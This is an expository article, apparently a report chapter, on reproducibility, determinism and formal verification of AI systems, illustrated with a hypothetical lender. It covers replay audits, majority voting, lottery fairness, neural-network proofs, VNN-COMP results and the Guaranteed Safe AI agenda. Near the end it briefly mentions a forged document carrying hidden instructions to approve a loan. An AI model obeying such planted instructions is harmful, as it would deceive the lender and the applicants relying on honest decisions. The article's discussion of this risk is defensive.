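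In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts at temperature zero. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template for the text around each prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A large gap therefore shows that a supplier is running something different, but not that its answers are worse.

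The method requires the model's weights, so a lender that rents a closed model has to trust the supplier or an auditor to check. At temperatures above zero, the supplier must also accept a seed and reveal how it samples. Checks at temperature zero need no seed, but a dishonest supplier could run the proper model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

### Replaying a chain of agents

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) applies replay to AI agents that work for different organisations. Each agent has a certificate that lists its model and tools and specifies how far a rerun may diverge from the original. A verifier reruns the agent's work from recorded inputs and flags any divergence beyond that threshold. In 15,120 comparisons of nine models from seven providers, the least repeatable model varied 5.8 times as much as the most repeatable one. A model that varies more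 needs a looser threshold, which makes it easier for a substitute model to pass.

If nobody can verify one agent in a chain, that undermines the verification of every agent after it. Suppose a language model reads salaries and passes them to an agent that releases loans. If nobody can replay the language model, a verifier can confirm that the second agent handled the figures properly, but not that the figures came from the declared model. Zhou therefore wants the most repeatable models in the middle of such chains.

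Zhou also calculates how much a clean record proves. If an agent departs from its declared behaviour in a share ε of its tasks, and each departure is detectable, it passes n random checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. This probability is at least α only if

ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

For an α of 0.05, the limit is about 3/n, or 0.1% after 3,000 checks. But a single check can miss a substitution. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 95% of tokens often still matched when a model had a minor set-up fault, so a short answer from the wrong model may be identical to one from the right model.

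### Failures that repeat and failures that do not

Replay can show that the declared model produced an output, but not that the output is right. If the model mistakes a yearly bonus for monthly pay, a trusted copy will make the same mistake and the check will pass.

Two systems that read payslips could both have an error rate of 3% even if only one of them is repeatable. System A, the repeatable one, always fails on the same 3% of payslips and never on the others. System B has a 3% chance of failing on any payslip in each run, independently of earlier runs.

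| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs of one random payslip reveal a failure | 3% | 26% |
| Error rate of a majority vote over three runs | 3% | 0.26% |
| One run on each of 100 payslips reveals a failure | 95% | 95% |

For B, the chance of at least one failure in ten runs is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. A majority vote over three runs goes wrong only if at least two of them fail, which has a probability of

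3 × 0.03² × 0.97 + 0.03³ ≈ 0.26%

The true figure may be lower, because two failed runs might give different wrong salaries. There would then be no majority, and an officer could look at the payslip. But rerunning A does not expose its errors. If it misreads a payslip once, it will misread it every time, and an officer who reruns it to be safe will become more confident in the wrong salary.

System A still has advantages. An engineer can reproduce its failures and test her repairs, and if the system reads a payslip correctly once, it will do so every time until somebody changes it. A tester can tell which kind of system she has by rerunning the payslips that failed. System A will fail on all of them again, and System B on about 3%.

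Either way, she needs to test many different payslips. If a system makes no mistakes on 3,000 payslips drawn at random from those it will process in use, its error rate is below the same limit of about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Running one payslip 3,000 times would be just as informative for B but no more informative than a single run for A, and she doesn't know in advance which she is testing. Repeatability cannot replace variety in the test cases unless there is a mathematical proof that covers a whole set of inputs.

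Making B repeatable does not reduce its error rate. If its failures come from random sampling, the lender can use the same seed for every run, so that each payslip always gets the same answer. But B will still get about 3% of payslips wrong and, like A, it will now fail on the same ones every time.

### A model that changes with the date

Even a perfectly repeatable model can respond to details that should not matter. Many suppliers add a hidden line with today's date to each prompt. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the date by running standard tests on nine models with every date in 2024. They kept everything else fixed and deterministic, and checked that none of the multiple-choice questions depended on the date.

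The gap between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5% on multiple-choice questions and 7.75% on school mathematics, with maximums of 6% and 14%. The gap between two ordinary days would be smaller, because these figures compare the extremes of a whole year. For one model, the typical spread in accuracy relative to its average was 0.78% across dates and 0.61% across batch sizes, so the date mattered only slightly more than the batch size. No date was better in general, since a date that raised one model's score was about as likely to lower another's.

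They also tested GPT-5.1 over one week in December 2025, running each test twice a day. Each day's two scores always matched, but the model's accuracy on one test varied by up to 4% from day to day. The matching scores suggest that the model was repeatable on any given date, though they do not prove that every answer matched. A lender that ran the same payslip through the model ten times on Monday might get ten identical answers, then a different one on Tuesday.

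To replay a disputed decision, the lender therefore needs the complete prompt, including any text the supplier added. If the supplier inserts the date on its own servers and does not let customers set it, the lender cannot repeat Monday's run on Tuesday, even if the servers are fully deterministic. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the prompt where possible, and otherwise keeping it constant and reporting it with the results.

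### *Stochastic CHAOS*

In January 2026, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argued that engineers should not make determinism the default for language models. A language model gives probabilities to many possible answers, and they think that reducing these to a single answer hides both what the model can do and how it can fail. They distinguish three kinds of stability:

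- Bitwise determinism, the strictest kind.
- Distributional reproducibility, in which single answers may vary but each answer keeps the same frequency. A model that writes "permanent" in 67% of runs this week should do so in about 67% of runs next week.
- Semantic stability, in which the wording may vary but the meaning does not.

They accept that bitwise determinism is valuable for debugging and regression testing, but want ordinary services to aim for the other two. Distributional reproducibility is not enough for a lender that wants one correct answer per payslip, because a model can meet that standard by consistently writing "permanent" in 67% of runs and something else in the other 33%.

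In their first experiment, 17 models answered questions from four language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive. The researchers compared a single answer, made by always taking the likeliest token, with a majority vote over ten answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7. They measured robustness as

average accuracy on three kinds of reworded question ÷ accuracy on the original questions

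GPT-4o scored 0.87 to 0.93 with voting, depending on the task, and 0.75 to 0.84 without it. Most other models also scored higher with voting, though Vicuna-7B scored slightly lower on one task. The ratio can also rise when a model gets more of the original questions wrong, so it does not measure accuracy.

A second experiment did measure accuracy. The models saw a few examples and then classified reviews and Reddit comments by sentiment or sarcasm. For most models, a single answer was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a vote over 16 answers. Voting improved the accuracy of Llama 3 70B, one of the strongest models, by only about 5 points on sentiment and 10 on sarcasm.

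In a third experiment, models summarised news articles according to instructions about length, content and style. With eight attempts instead of one, the success rate of Mixtral-8×22B rose from 49% to 68%, and that of the much smaller Phi-2 from 30% to 35%. But the program chose among the eight attempts using the same scores that defined success, and one of those scores compared each attempt with a summary written by a person. A user who needs a summary does not have a human-written one for comparison, so these gains are larger than she could expect.

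The paper also shows signs of haste. One graph's caption includes the word "Placeholder". According to the text, accuracy in the second experiment kept rising up to 64 votes, yet a map of the results for Mistral-7B reportedly shows the gain on sentiment collapsing above 32. The general finding that voting often helps is plausible, and earlier research on reasoning supports it, but the exact figures may be unreliable.

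### Variety from a recorded seed

These experiments compare one answer with many, so they do not show that randomness itself is useful. In the same map for Mistral-7B, the gain also collapsed with fewer than four answers, which suggests that it came mostly from voting. Voting needs answers that differ from one another, but those answers can still be repeatable. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, token sampling is deterministic once the seed is fixed, and only rounding differences in the raw scores can change the result. The lender could sample 16 answers from 16 recorded seeds, take the majority, and reproduce all the answers in an audit, provided that its servers' arithmetic is also repeatable.

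Joshi and colleagues see a conflict here partly because their definition of bitwise determinism rules out sampling. Qin and colleagues' definition for Vosti counts the sampler's starting state as part of the request, so it allows a different answer for each seed. The engineers at Thinking Machines wanted to remove variation that depends on how busy a server is, and *Stochastic CHAOS* does not show that this kind of variation improves answers.

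Much of the paper is better read as an argument against always taking the likeliest token. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a question that a model answers correctly in 60% of sampled runs, although the likeliest first tokens lead to a wrong answer. A program that always takes the likeliest token fails on this question every time, like system A. A vote over nine samples is right about 73% of the time. But voting amplifies whichever answer the model gives most often, so if the model were right in only 40% of runs and always gave the same wrong answer in the others, the vote would be right 27% of the time.

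The warning about safety tests is also sound for any system that samples its output when deployed. If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt in 1% of runs, ten runs will miss it about 90% of the time, and a test that always picks the most likely token may never find it. Testers should use the same settings as the model's users and run each prompt many times.

### Lotteries for scarce goods

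A different objection to determinism is that it can be unfair. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, consider goods such as kidneys, jobs and places on training schemes, when more people deserve them than can have them. They rely on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is a reason why fairness requires that a particular person receive a good. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

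1. A stronger claim should bring a better chance of getting the good, but it should not cancel a weaker one.
2. A program that always picks the highest scores gives everyone below the cut-off no chance at all.
3. So a fair allocation of scarce goods often requires a lottery, weighted by the strength of people's claims.

Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 51% chance of survival and the other 49%. Always choosing the first ignores the second patient's claim because of a tiny difference. Brad Hooker argued against Broome that weighted lotteries can be very unfair. In the version of this objection that Jain and colleagues discuss, a patient with a 1% chance of survival could win the kidney over one with a 99% chance. In response, they propose partial lotteries, which give some of the goods directly to the strongest claimants and draw lots only among people near the cut-off.

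Their second argument does not depend on Broome. Scores are uncertain, and equally accurate models often disagree about the same person, as Rudin's work on readable models also suggests. If many organisations use the same model, it makes mistakes about the same people everywhere. If three lenders all use system A, the 3% of applicants whose payslips it misreads will get a wrong figure from all three. If each lender runs its own copy of system B, all three will get the figure wrong for about one applicant in 37,000.

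A lottery gives some goods to people who need them less. Jain and colleagues estimated how much this matters using records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland. They assumed that a quarter of these people could get help finding work, and counted a place as well used if the person would otherwise have been out of work for at least a year. Giving the places to the people with the highest scores used about 63% of them well, compared with about 44% for a purely random choice. They then gave half of the places to the top scorers and held a weighted lottery for the rest among people near the cut-off. This reduced the share of well-used places by only 0.8%.

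Another version of the lottery used disagreement between models. The researchers trained a model 11 times on random halves of the data. Anyone whom all 11 versions put in the top quarter got a place, and everyone else's chance was proportional to the number of versions that put them there. With one type of model, the lottery decided 32% of the places, and the share of well-used places fell from 64.3% to 64.1%. This means that about 20 more of every 10,000 places would go to people who would have found work within a year anyway.

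Someone who cares only about total benefit can still object to those 20 places. Jain and colleagues reply that fairness can count as a benefit, and that some of the loss may not be real because the scores and the definition of need are uncertain. The measured loss is evidence against the second point, at least for that definition of need, but it is so small that even a modest concern for fairness would outweigh it.

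Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from the argument, because defendants do not compete for verdicts and each deserves a judgement on the evidence. The imaginary lender's applicants do not compete either if it lends to everyone who scores 0.2 or less. They would compete if it had too little money to fund every sound applicant. Even then, a loan differs from a kidney or a training place, because a borrower who cannot repay may end up worse off than if she had lost the draw.

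The argument also does not justify leaving decisions to accidental variation. Jain and colleagues reject the inconsistency of human judges as a substitute for a lottery because it does not give people chances that match their claims. Rounding differences on a busy server have the same fault. A proper lottery can also be repeatable. If the lender records the seed and the weights, an auditor can rerun the draw and confirm who won. The lender would have to commit to the seed before knowing who had applied, or let an outside body choose it. Otherwise, its staff could try seeds until one gave a friend the loan.

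## Mathematical guarantees about a model's behaviour

Correct results on 3,000 test applications are only statistical evidence of how the lender's network will handle the next one. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification for every input in a stated set, even if the set is infinite. The proof holds even if nobody understands how the network reaches its answers. However, researchers can prove only some properties of some networks, and a proof that covers the wrong property or rests on a false assumption can make people overconfident.

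### Local robustness

Most proofs about neural networks concern local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an input x if no input within a distance r changes its answer:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance r of x

Distance often means the largest change in any single number. For the lender, local robustness could mean that changing any or all of an applicant's forty figures by up to 1% would never turn her approval into a refusal.

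*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the verification problem more generally as showing that no input in a set X leads to an output in an unsafe set S. For local robustness, X contains the inputs near x, and S contains every answer except the one the network gives for x. The lender could instead let X contain every applicant who missed five or more payments, and S every score of 0.2 or less. A proof would then show that the network never accepts such an applicant.

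A network that approves some applicants and declines others cannot be locally robust everywhere, because a tiny change reverses the decision for possible applicants right on the boundary between the two. A network that declines everybody is locally robust everywhere, but it is not useful. A proof of local robustness for a particular applicant shows the lender that she is not on this boundary, so small errors in her data did not determine the decision.

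### A proof by interval bounds

The simplest proofs follow a range of values through the network. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x and y, and approves an applicant if its output is positive:

h₁ = ReLU(x − y)

h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1)

output = h₁ − 0.5 × h₂ + 0.1

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. For an applicant with x = 1 and y = 0.5, both h₁ and h₂ are 0.5 and the output is 0.35. The lender wants to prove that the output stays positive if each input changes by up to r. When r is 0.10, the proof goes as follows:

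1. x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and y lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. x − y is at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. These numbers are positive, so h₁ has the same limits.
3. x + y − 1 is at least 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.7, so h₂ also lies between 0.3 and 0.7.
4. The output cannot be lower than it would be with the smallest h₁ and the largest h₂, which is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.05.

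The lower bound is positive, so the network approves every applicant in the range.

When r is 0.15, h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The lower bound is 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.10, so the proof fails. But the property is true, because the lowest output the network can produce is 0.05, at x = 0.85 and y = 0.65. The calculation combined the smallest h₁, which requires x to be 0.85, with the largest h₂, which requires x to be 1.15.

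For r below 0.25, the interval bound in this network is 0.35 − 3r and the true minimum is 0.35 − 2r. The method can prove the property only up to a radius of about 0.117, although the property holds up to 0.175. Such a method is sound because it never proves a false property, but incomplete because it fails to prove some true ones. In a deep network, the gap between the computed bounds and the true range can grow from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

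### Tighter bounds

One remedy is to split the range and prove each part separately. With r at 0.15, two cuts in the range of x are enough:

| Range of x | Lower bound on the output |
|---|---|
| 0.85 to 0.925 | 0.0125 |
| 0.925 to 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 1.00 to 1.15 | 0.05 |

All three bounds are positive, and together the ranges cover every case. Programs that verify networks call this branch and bound.

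The programs can also track how each value depends on the inputs. In the example, both ReLUs receive positive numbers throughout the range, so the output is 0.5x − 1.5y + 0.6, and the program finds its exact minimum, 0.05, without splitting. If a ReLU could receive either a positive or a negative number, the program either encloses its output between two straight lines, which loses some precision, or treats the two cases separately. With n such ReLUs, there may be 2ⁿ combinations of cases.

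When r is 0.20, the property is false, because an applicant with x = 0.8 and y = 0.7 gets an output of −0.05. A verifier that finds this applicant can report her as a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once.

### Collision avoidance for aircraft

Before *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), dedicated verification tools could handle at most a network with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. *Reluplex* proved properties of 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. The networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. They take the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder as input, and output an advisory that the way is clear or that the aircraft should turn.

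Katz and colleagues proved, for instance, that the networks always report a clear path if the intruder is far enough away, and never do so if it is close and on a collision course. They also proved local robustness for certain inputs. Their method searches for a counterexample:

1. It writes the network's calculations, together with the claim that the property fails, as a list of conditions on the values of the units.
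2. It starts with values that break some of the conditions and repairs them one at a time.
3. If it cannot repair a ReLU condition in this way, it considers the positive and negative cases separately.
4. If it finds values that meet every condition, they are a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, there is no counterexample and the property is proved.

With 300 units, there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, a 91-digit number. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. But on these networks, their program could ignore many of the ReLUs and rarely had to split one into cases.

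The properties concern the advice, which a pilot or autopilot still has to act on. An aviation regulator would also want evidence about the sensors and the rest of the aircraft.

### Network sizes in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 programs performed on hardware of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, solved 94% of them. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Its results on some of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

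| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, which classifies photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

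The collision-avoidance problems originally took from seconds to days to solve, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds each.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winning verifier solved every problem on VGG16 but left more than a third unsolved on transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, which contain more complicated operations than ReLU. These results do not estimate how often verification would succeed on an ordinary network. The transformer benchmark, for example, excludes images that were easy to verify and those for which its designers found a counterexample.

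The traffic-sign results show that a network can score well on its test set without being robust. Two of the three networks recognised more than 95% of the German signs in their test set. Yet α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 robustness properties, and no program proved any of the 45. However, the benchmark used only three images per network, and some properties allowed quite large changes in brightness.

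Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but the training may make it less accurate. One group of networks in the competition classifies small photographs into ten categories. A network trained to tolerate changes of up to 2 of the 255 brightness levels classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove its answer correct and robust for 66.0%. A network of the same design trained to tolerate changes of up to 8 levels classified 57.2% correctly, and the provable share was 35.5%. A lender that insisted on proofs covering large changes might end up with a network that makes more wrong decisions about applications containing no errors.

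### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a complicated program and may have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. An answer counts as incorrect if a verifier claims a proof and someone produces a valid counterexample, or if the verifier reports a counterexample that is invalid or missing. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 incorrect answers out of 2,731. Even α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark that its own team had designed to expose unsound verifiers.

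False proofs can escape notice if nobody finds a counterexample. A program called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, while the winner reported 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers, so ACT's result might be a real advance or might include false proofs. The organisers also marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect.

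The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no incorrect answers. Its developers made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Users who trust Vibecheck because of its competition record are relying on test results, the kind of evidence that proofs were meant to improve on. They would have a better reason to trust it if it wrote out each proof in a form that a much simpler program could check. The three ranges in the example above are a proof of this kind, because a reader can confirm each bound by hand. Ladner and colleagues hope to require checkable proofs in future competitions.

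Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers' proofs assume exact arithmetic. A guarantee with a margin of 0.05 will survive rounding, but one with a margin of 0.00000001 may not. The competition's organisers ran every proposed counterexample in one fixed version of the software, and did not penalise a program if the output missed the required value by 0.0001 or less. They concede that borderline cases may give different results on another machine. Some verifiers, such as PyRAT, account for rounding when they run on ordinary processors. Vosti's proof of repeatability similarly depends on assumptions about the compiler and the chip.

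### Certificates from random noise

A guarantee does not need a deterministic procedure. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published an influential analysis of randomised smoothing, a method that adds noise to the input on purpose:

1. The program makes many copies of the input and adds random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
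2. It runs the network on all the copies and returns the most common answer.
3. From the counts, it calculates a probability p_A that the most common answer almost certainly reaches, and a probability p_B that every other answer almost certainly stays below.

The answer then stays the same for any change to the input shorter than

R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If there are only two possible answers, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

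The reason is that moving the input by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the share of each answer can change. With two answers, the probability of the leading one cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d ÷ σ)

and this stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

Suppose the lender converts an applicant's forty figures to comparable units, sets σ to 0.25, and finds that the network approves all of 1,000 noisy copies. At 99.9% confidence, the true probability of approval is at least 0.001^(1/1000), or about 99.3%, so R is about 0.62. If the network approved all of 100,000 copies, R would rise only to about 0.95. The formula uses straight-line distance, so with a radius of 0.62, all forty figures could change at once by about 0.10 each.

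The formula is a proved theorem, but p_A comes from a sample, so each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The system's answers are still very stable. If the network approves 99.3% of noisy copies, a majority vote over 1,000 new copies will practically never go the other way. The program also uses only the network's outputs, so it works on networks too large for interval bounds.

The lender would have to run the network thousands of times for each certificate. It would also have to use the noisy vote for real decisions, because the certificate does not cover the original network. A larger σ can increase the radius, but it also makes good and bad applicants harder to tell apart. Two VNN-COMP entrants, NNV and n2v, use conformal prediction for networks too large for their exact methods. This is also a statistical method and gives only probabilistic guarantees.

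### Language models

The lender's language model presents a harder problem. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that only runs a model, without analysing its interior, would in the worst case have to try every sequence. It concludes that practical proofs need a structured set of inputs, such as all texts that follow a certain grammar. For the lender, that set might be every payslip that fits one employer's template.

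The same paper argues against another solution, limiting how fast a network's output can change anywhere. Such a limit would give a certificate for every input at once. But transformers work partly by attending closely to a few tokens and ignoring others, and the limit interferes with this. The resulting models lose accuracy, and their certified radii are small.

It is also unclear what local robustness should mean for text. The model's answer should change if a one-digit edit to a payslip raises the salary from £2,100 to £3,100, but not if the word "salary" is replaced with "pay". The lender would have to specify which edits preserve the meaning, and no simple measure of distance between texts identifies them.

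The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP shows how researchers get around some of this. One of its tasks is to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. The designers wrote variations of each sentence, used a language model to turn each variation into a point with 30 coordinates, and drew the smallest box that contained all the points. The verifier then had to prove that a small network with about 4,000 parameters recognised every point in the box. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

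These proofs cover the small network but not the language model that produced the numbers. A rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

### World model, specification and verifier

Proofs about a network's outputs do not show what happens after somebody acts on them. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more ambitious plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want an AI system to come with a quantitative guarantee about its effects, which requires three components:

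- A world model, which is a mathematical description of the system's environment and how it changes.
- A safety specification, which states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or a sound upper limit on the probability that it does. The developers may use several world models if they are unsure which is right.

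Katz and colleagues proved that a network gives particular advice when an intruder aircraft is close. Proving that two aircraft will not collide would also require a world model that covers how fast each aircraft can turn, how long the pilot takes to respond and how inaccurate the sensors may be. The specification might require that the aircraft never come within 150 metres of each other. A verifier would have to consider the network, the aircraft and the pilot together over the whole encounter.

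### Modelling the physical world

In the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can build good enough world models. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which is very hard to obtain. He adds that engineers have known about these limitations for decades, and is puzzled that leading advocates of verification mostly dismiss them.

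The following inequality shows why this matters:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, given that the world model is right) + P(the world model is wrong)

Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of an aircraft collision is at most one in a million if the world model is right. If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters, the guaranteed limit for the real aircraft rises to slightly more than 1 in 100. Developers have to reduce that 1% chance through measurement and testing rather than a better proof, and it may be hard even to estimate.

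*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates part of this objection. The detail a world model needs depends on the specification and on where people will use the system, so the model does not have to be complete. It should cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. For example, the model can allow for every manoeuvre the intruder aircraft can physically perform instead of predicting what its pilot will do. It can also allow for sensor error by covering a range of possible starting positions.

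This reply works well for aircraft, because engineers know the limits of how aircraft can move. It is much weaker for a system that designs drugs, since nobody has a comparable list of everything a new molecule might do in a human body. And if the model is so cautious that it allows too many impossible combinations, the verifier may fail to prove that a safe system is safe, as with interval bounds. The developers might then have to restrict the system until it is no longer useful.

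A system can also check its model against the world while running. Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on these ideas, includes such monitoring in her plans. If an intruder turned faster than the model allows, the monitor would raise an alarm. This helps only if the monitor detects the mismatch before harm occurs and the system has a safe response.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk given in a personal capacity, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one approach among several, but thinks that many papers claim far too much for it. Chip designers already combine methods in this way, proving small parts correct and testing the larger design with random inputs.

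Another reply is to extract the algorithm a neural network has learned and verify that instead of the network. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark described a small network that had learned to add numbers. His team used software to extract the learned algorithm as a Python program, then proved that it adds any numbers correctly, including ones absent from the training data. Tegmark called this a toy example. Addition also has an exact definition, and so far nobody has shown that a network used to judge loan applications or read letters contains a short program of this kind.

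Tegmark proposes making it illegal to release artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) without at least a quantitative limit on its risks, just as companies may not sell drugs without one. The comparison supports requiring evidence but not proofs, because drug companies get their figures from trials on patients.

### Stating what counts as harm

A verifier checks a model against the specification it receives, so someone has to write down what harm means. This is easy for two aircraft that must stay 150 metres apart, but much harder for a lender that wants its system not to harm applicants.

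Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis that she published in May 2026, suggests that a specification might limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. One way to write this is

P(harm if the system acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ δ

where δ is the extra risk that people are willing to accept. If harm means bankruptcy after a loan, a system that refuses everybody satisfies the formula perfectly. The lender could broaden the definition of harm to include refusing someone who would have repaid. But a system that does nothing does not approve anyone either, so a refusal still adds no harm by comparison. The lender would have to compare the system with something else, such as the decisions of its present officers, or add a separate requirement that it approve enough loans.

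Mathematics cannot settle which comparison is right, or whether treating neighbourhoods alike means equal approval rates or equal error rates. Ammann accepts that specifications involve choices about acceptable risk and whose preferences count. She wants the people affected to deliberate about these choices, with software that shows them unusual cases and hidden assumptions. She also observes that as AI systems take over finding proofs, trust will come to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to audit these.

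Robin Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the difficulty of specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules is fundamental, not merely practical. Part of his case is that when a system checks the meaning of its own behaviour, even simplified versions of the problem are NP-complete. Verification may still be practical, since the problem that Katz and colleagues studied is also NP-complete and programs now solve the standard collision-avoidance cases in minutes or less. A specification that omits an important kind of harm is a more serious problem, because faster computers will not reveal the omission.

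An incomplete specification could still help the lender. A proof that more missed payments never improve an applicant's score would rule out one kind of absurd decision, whatever the right definition of fairness is. Such a property was awkward to write down until recently because it compares the network's outputs for two applicants. VNN-LIB 2.0, a specification language released in 2026, can describe several runs of the same network in one property.

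### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The most prominent public attempt to build Guaranteed Safe AI has changed direction. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, is funding the programme with £59 million, and Dalrymple led it at first. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should interact with the world only through a verified "gatekeeper".

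By late 2025, the programme was about to choose a team to develop specialised machine learning for this purpose. In an interview published that November, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped the selection because the programme's leaders thought they would more likely than not choose nobody. They expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same capabilities soon, so they moved the £18 million set aside for this work to developing mathematical tools. Ammann says the plan also changed because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

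ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the agency also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems but will complete the first-round projects, one of which models drug companies' supply chains. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, and Ammann has replaced him as director. The programme now concentrates on tools that let large numbers of AI agents write formal models and proofs, and on cybersecurity. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. These include work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices.

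The new tools work because a proof can be much easier to check than to find. An AI system might search for a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence implies that, for example, a power grid stays stable. A small, trusted program then checks the certificate, so nobody has to trust or understand the AI that found it. Whoever receives the certificate must still make sure that it applies to the version of the system they are using.

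ARIA made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, so the change does not show that the original idea was unworkable. But the programme has moved much of its effort from guaranteeing what an AI system does in the world to using AI to prove things about software. Dickson's objection has less force there because the rules of software are written down. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

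## Placing a language model inside rule-based software

A lender can prove very little about the language model that reads its payslips, but it can control what happens to the model's answers. Engineers have developed several designs that leave the model unpredictable and limit what its output can do:

- In a fixed workflow, ordinary code decides the order of the steps and calls the model only when a step needs judgement.
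- In a compiled system, the model writes a program or a set of rules once, people review it, and only the reviewed version runs.
- In a propose-and-check system, the model suggests an answer or an action, and a deterministic program accepts or rejects it.

### Code that decides the order of steps

Most AI agents choose their own next step. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that they shouldn't when people already know the steps. In their example, an agent has to fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. It may fetch the first page twice, miss the fifth or stop too early, whereas a three-line loop in an ordinary program always visits all eight. The chance of a mistake also grows with the length of the task. If an agent makes each choice correctly 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the task, it will complete a 50-choice task only about 61% of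 the time. That figure is pessimistic because an agent can sometimes notice a missing page and go back for it, but only the loop guarantees that every page is visited.

The lender's fixed workflow might go as follows:

1. The program checks that the application includes a payslip, a bank statement and an employer's letter, and asks the applicant for anything missing.
2. It calls the language model once for each document, with a narrow question such as "What is the monthly take-home pay?"
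3. It rejects any answer that is not in the required format.
4. If the payslip and the bank statement give figures for pay that differ by more than 5%, it sends the application to an officer.
5. Otherwise, it passes the figures to the scoring network and applies the cut-off of 0.2.

The model can still misread a payslip, but it cannot skip the comparison in step 4. If a forged letter contains hidden instructions to approve the loan, the model cannot carry them out.

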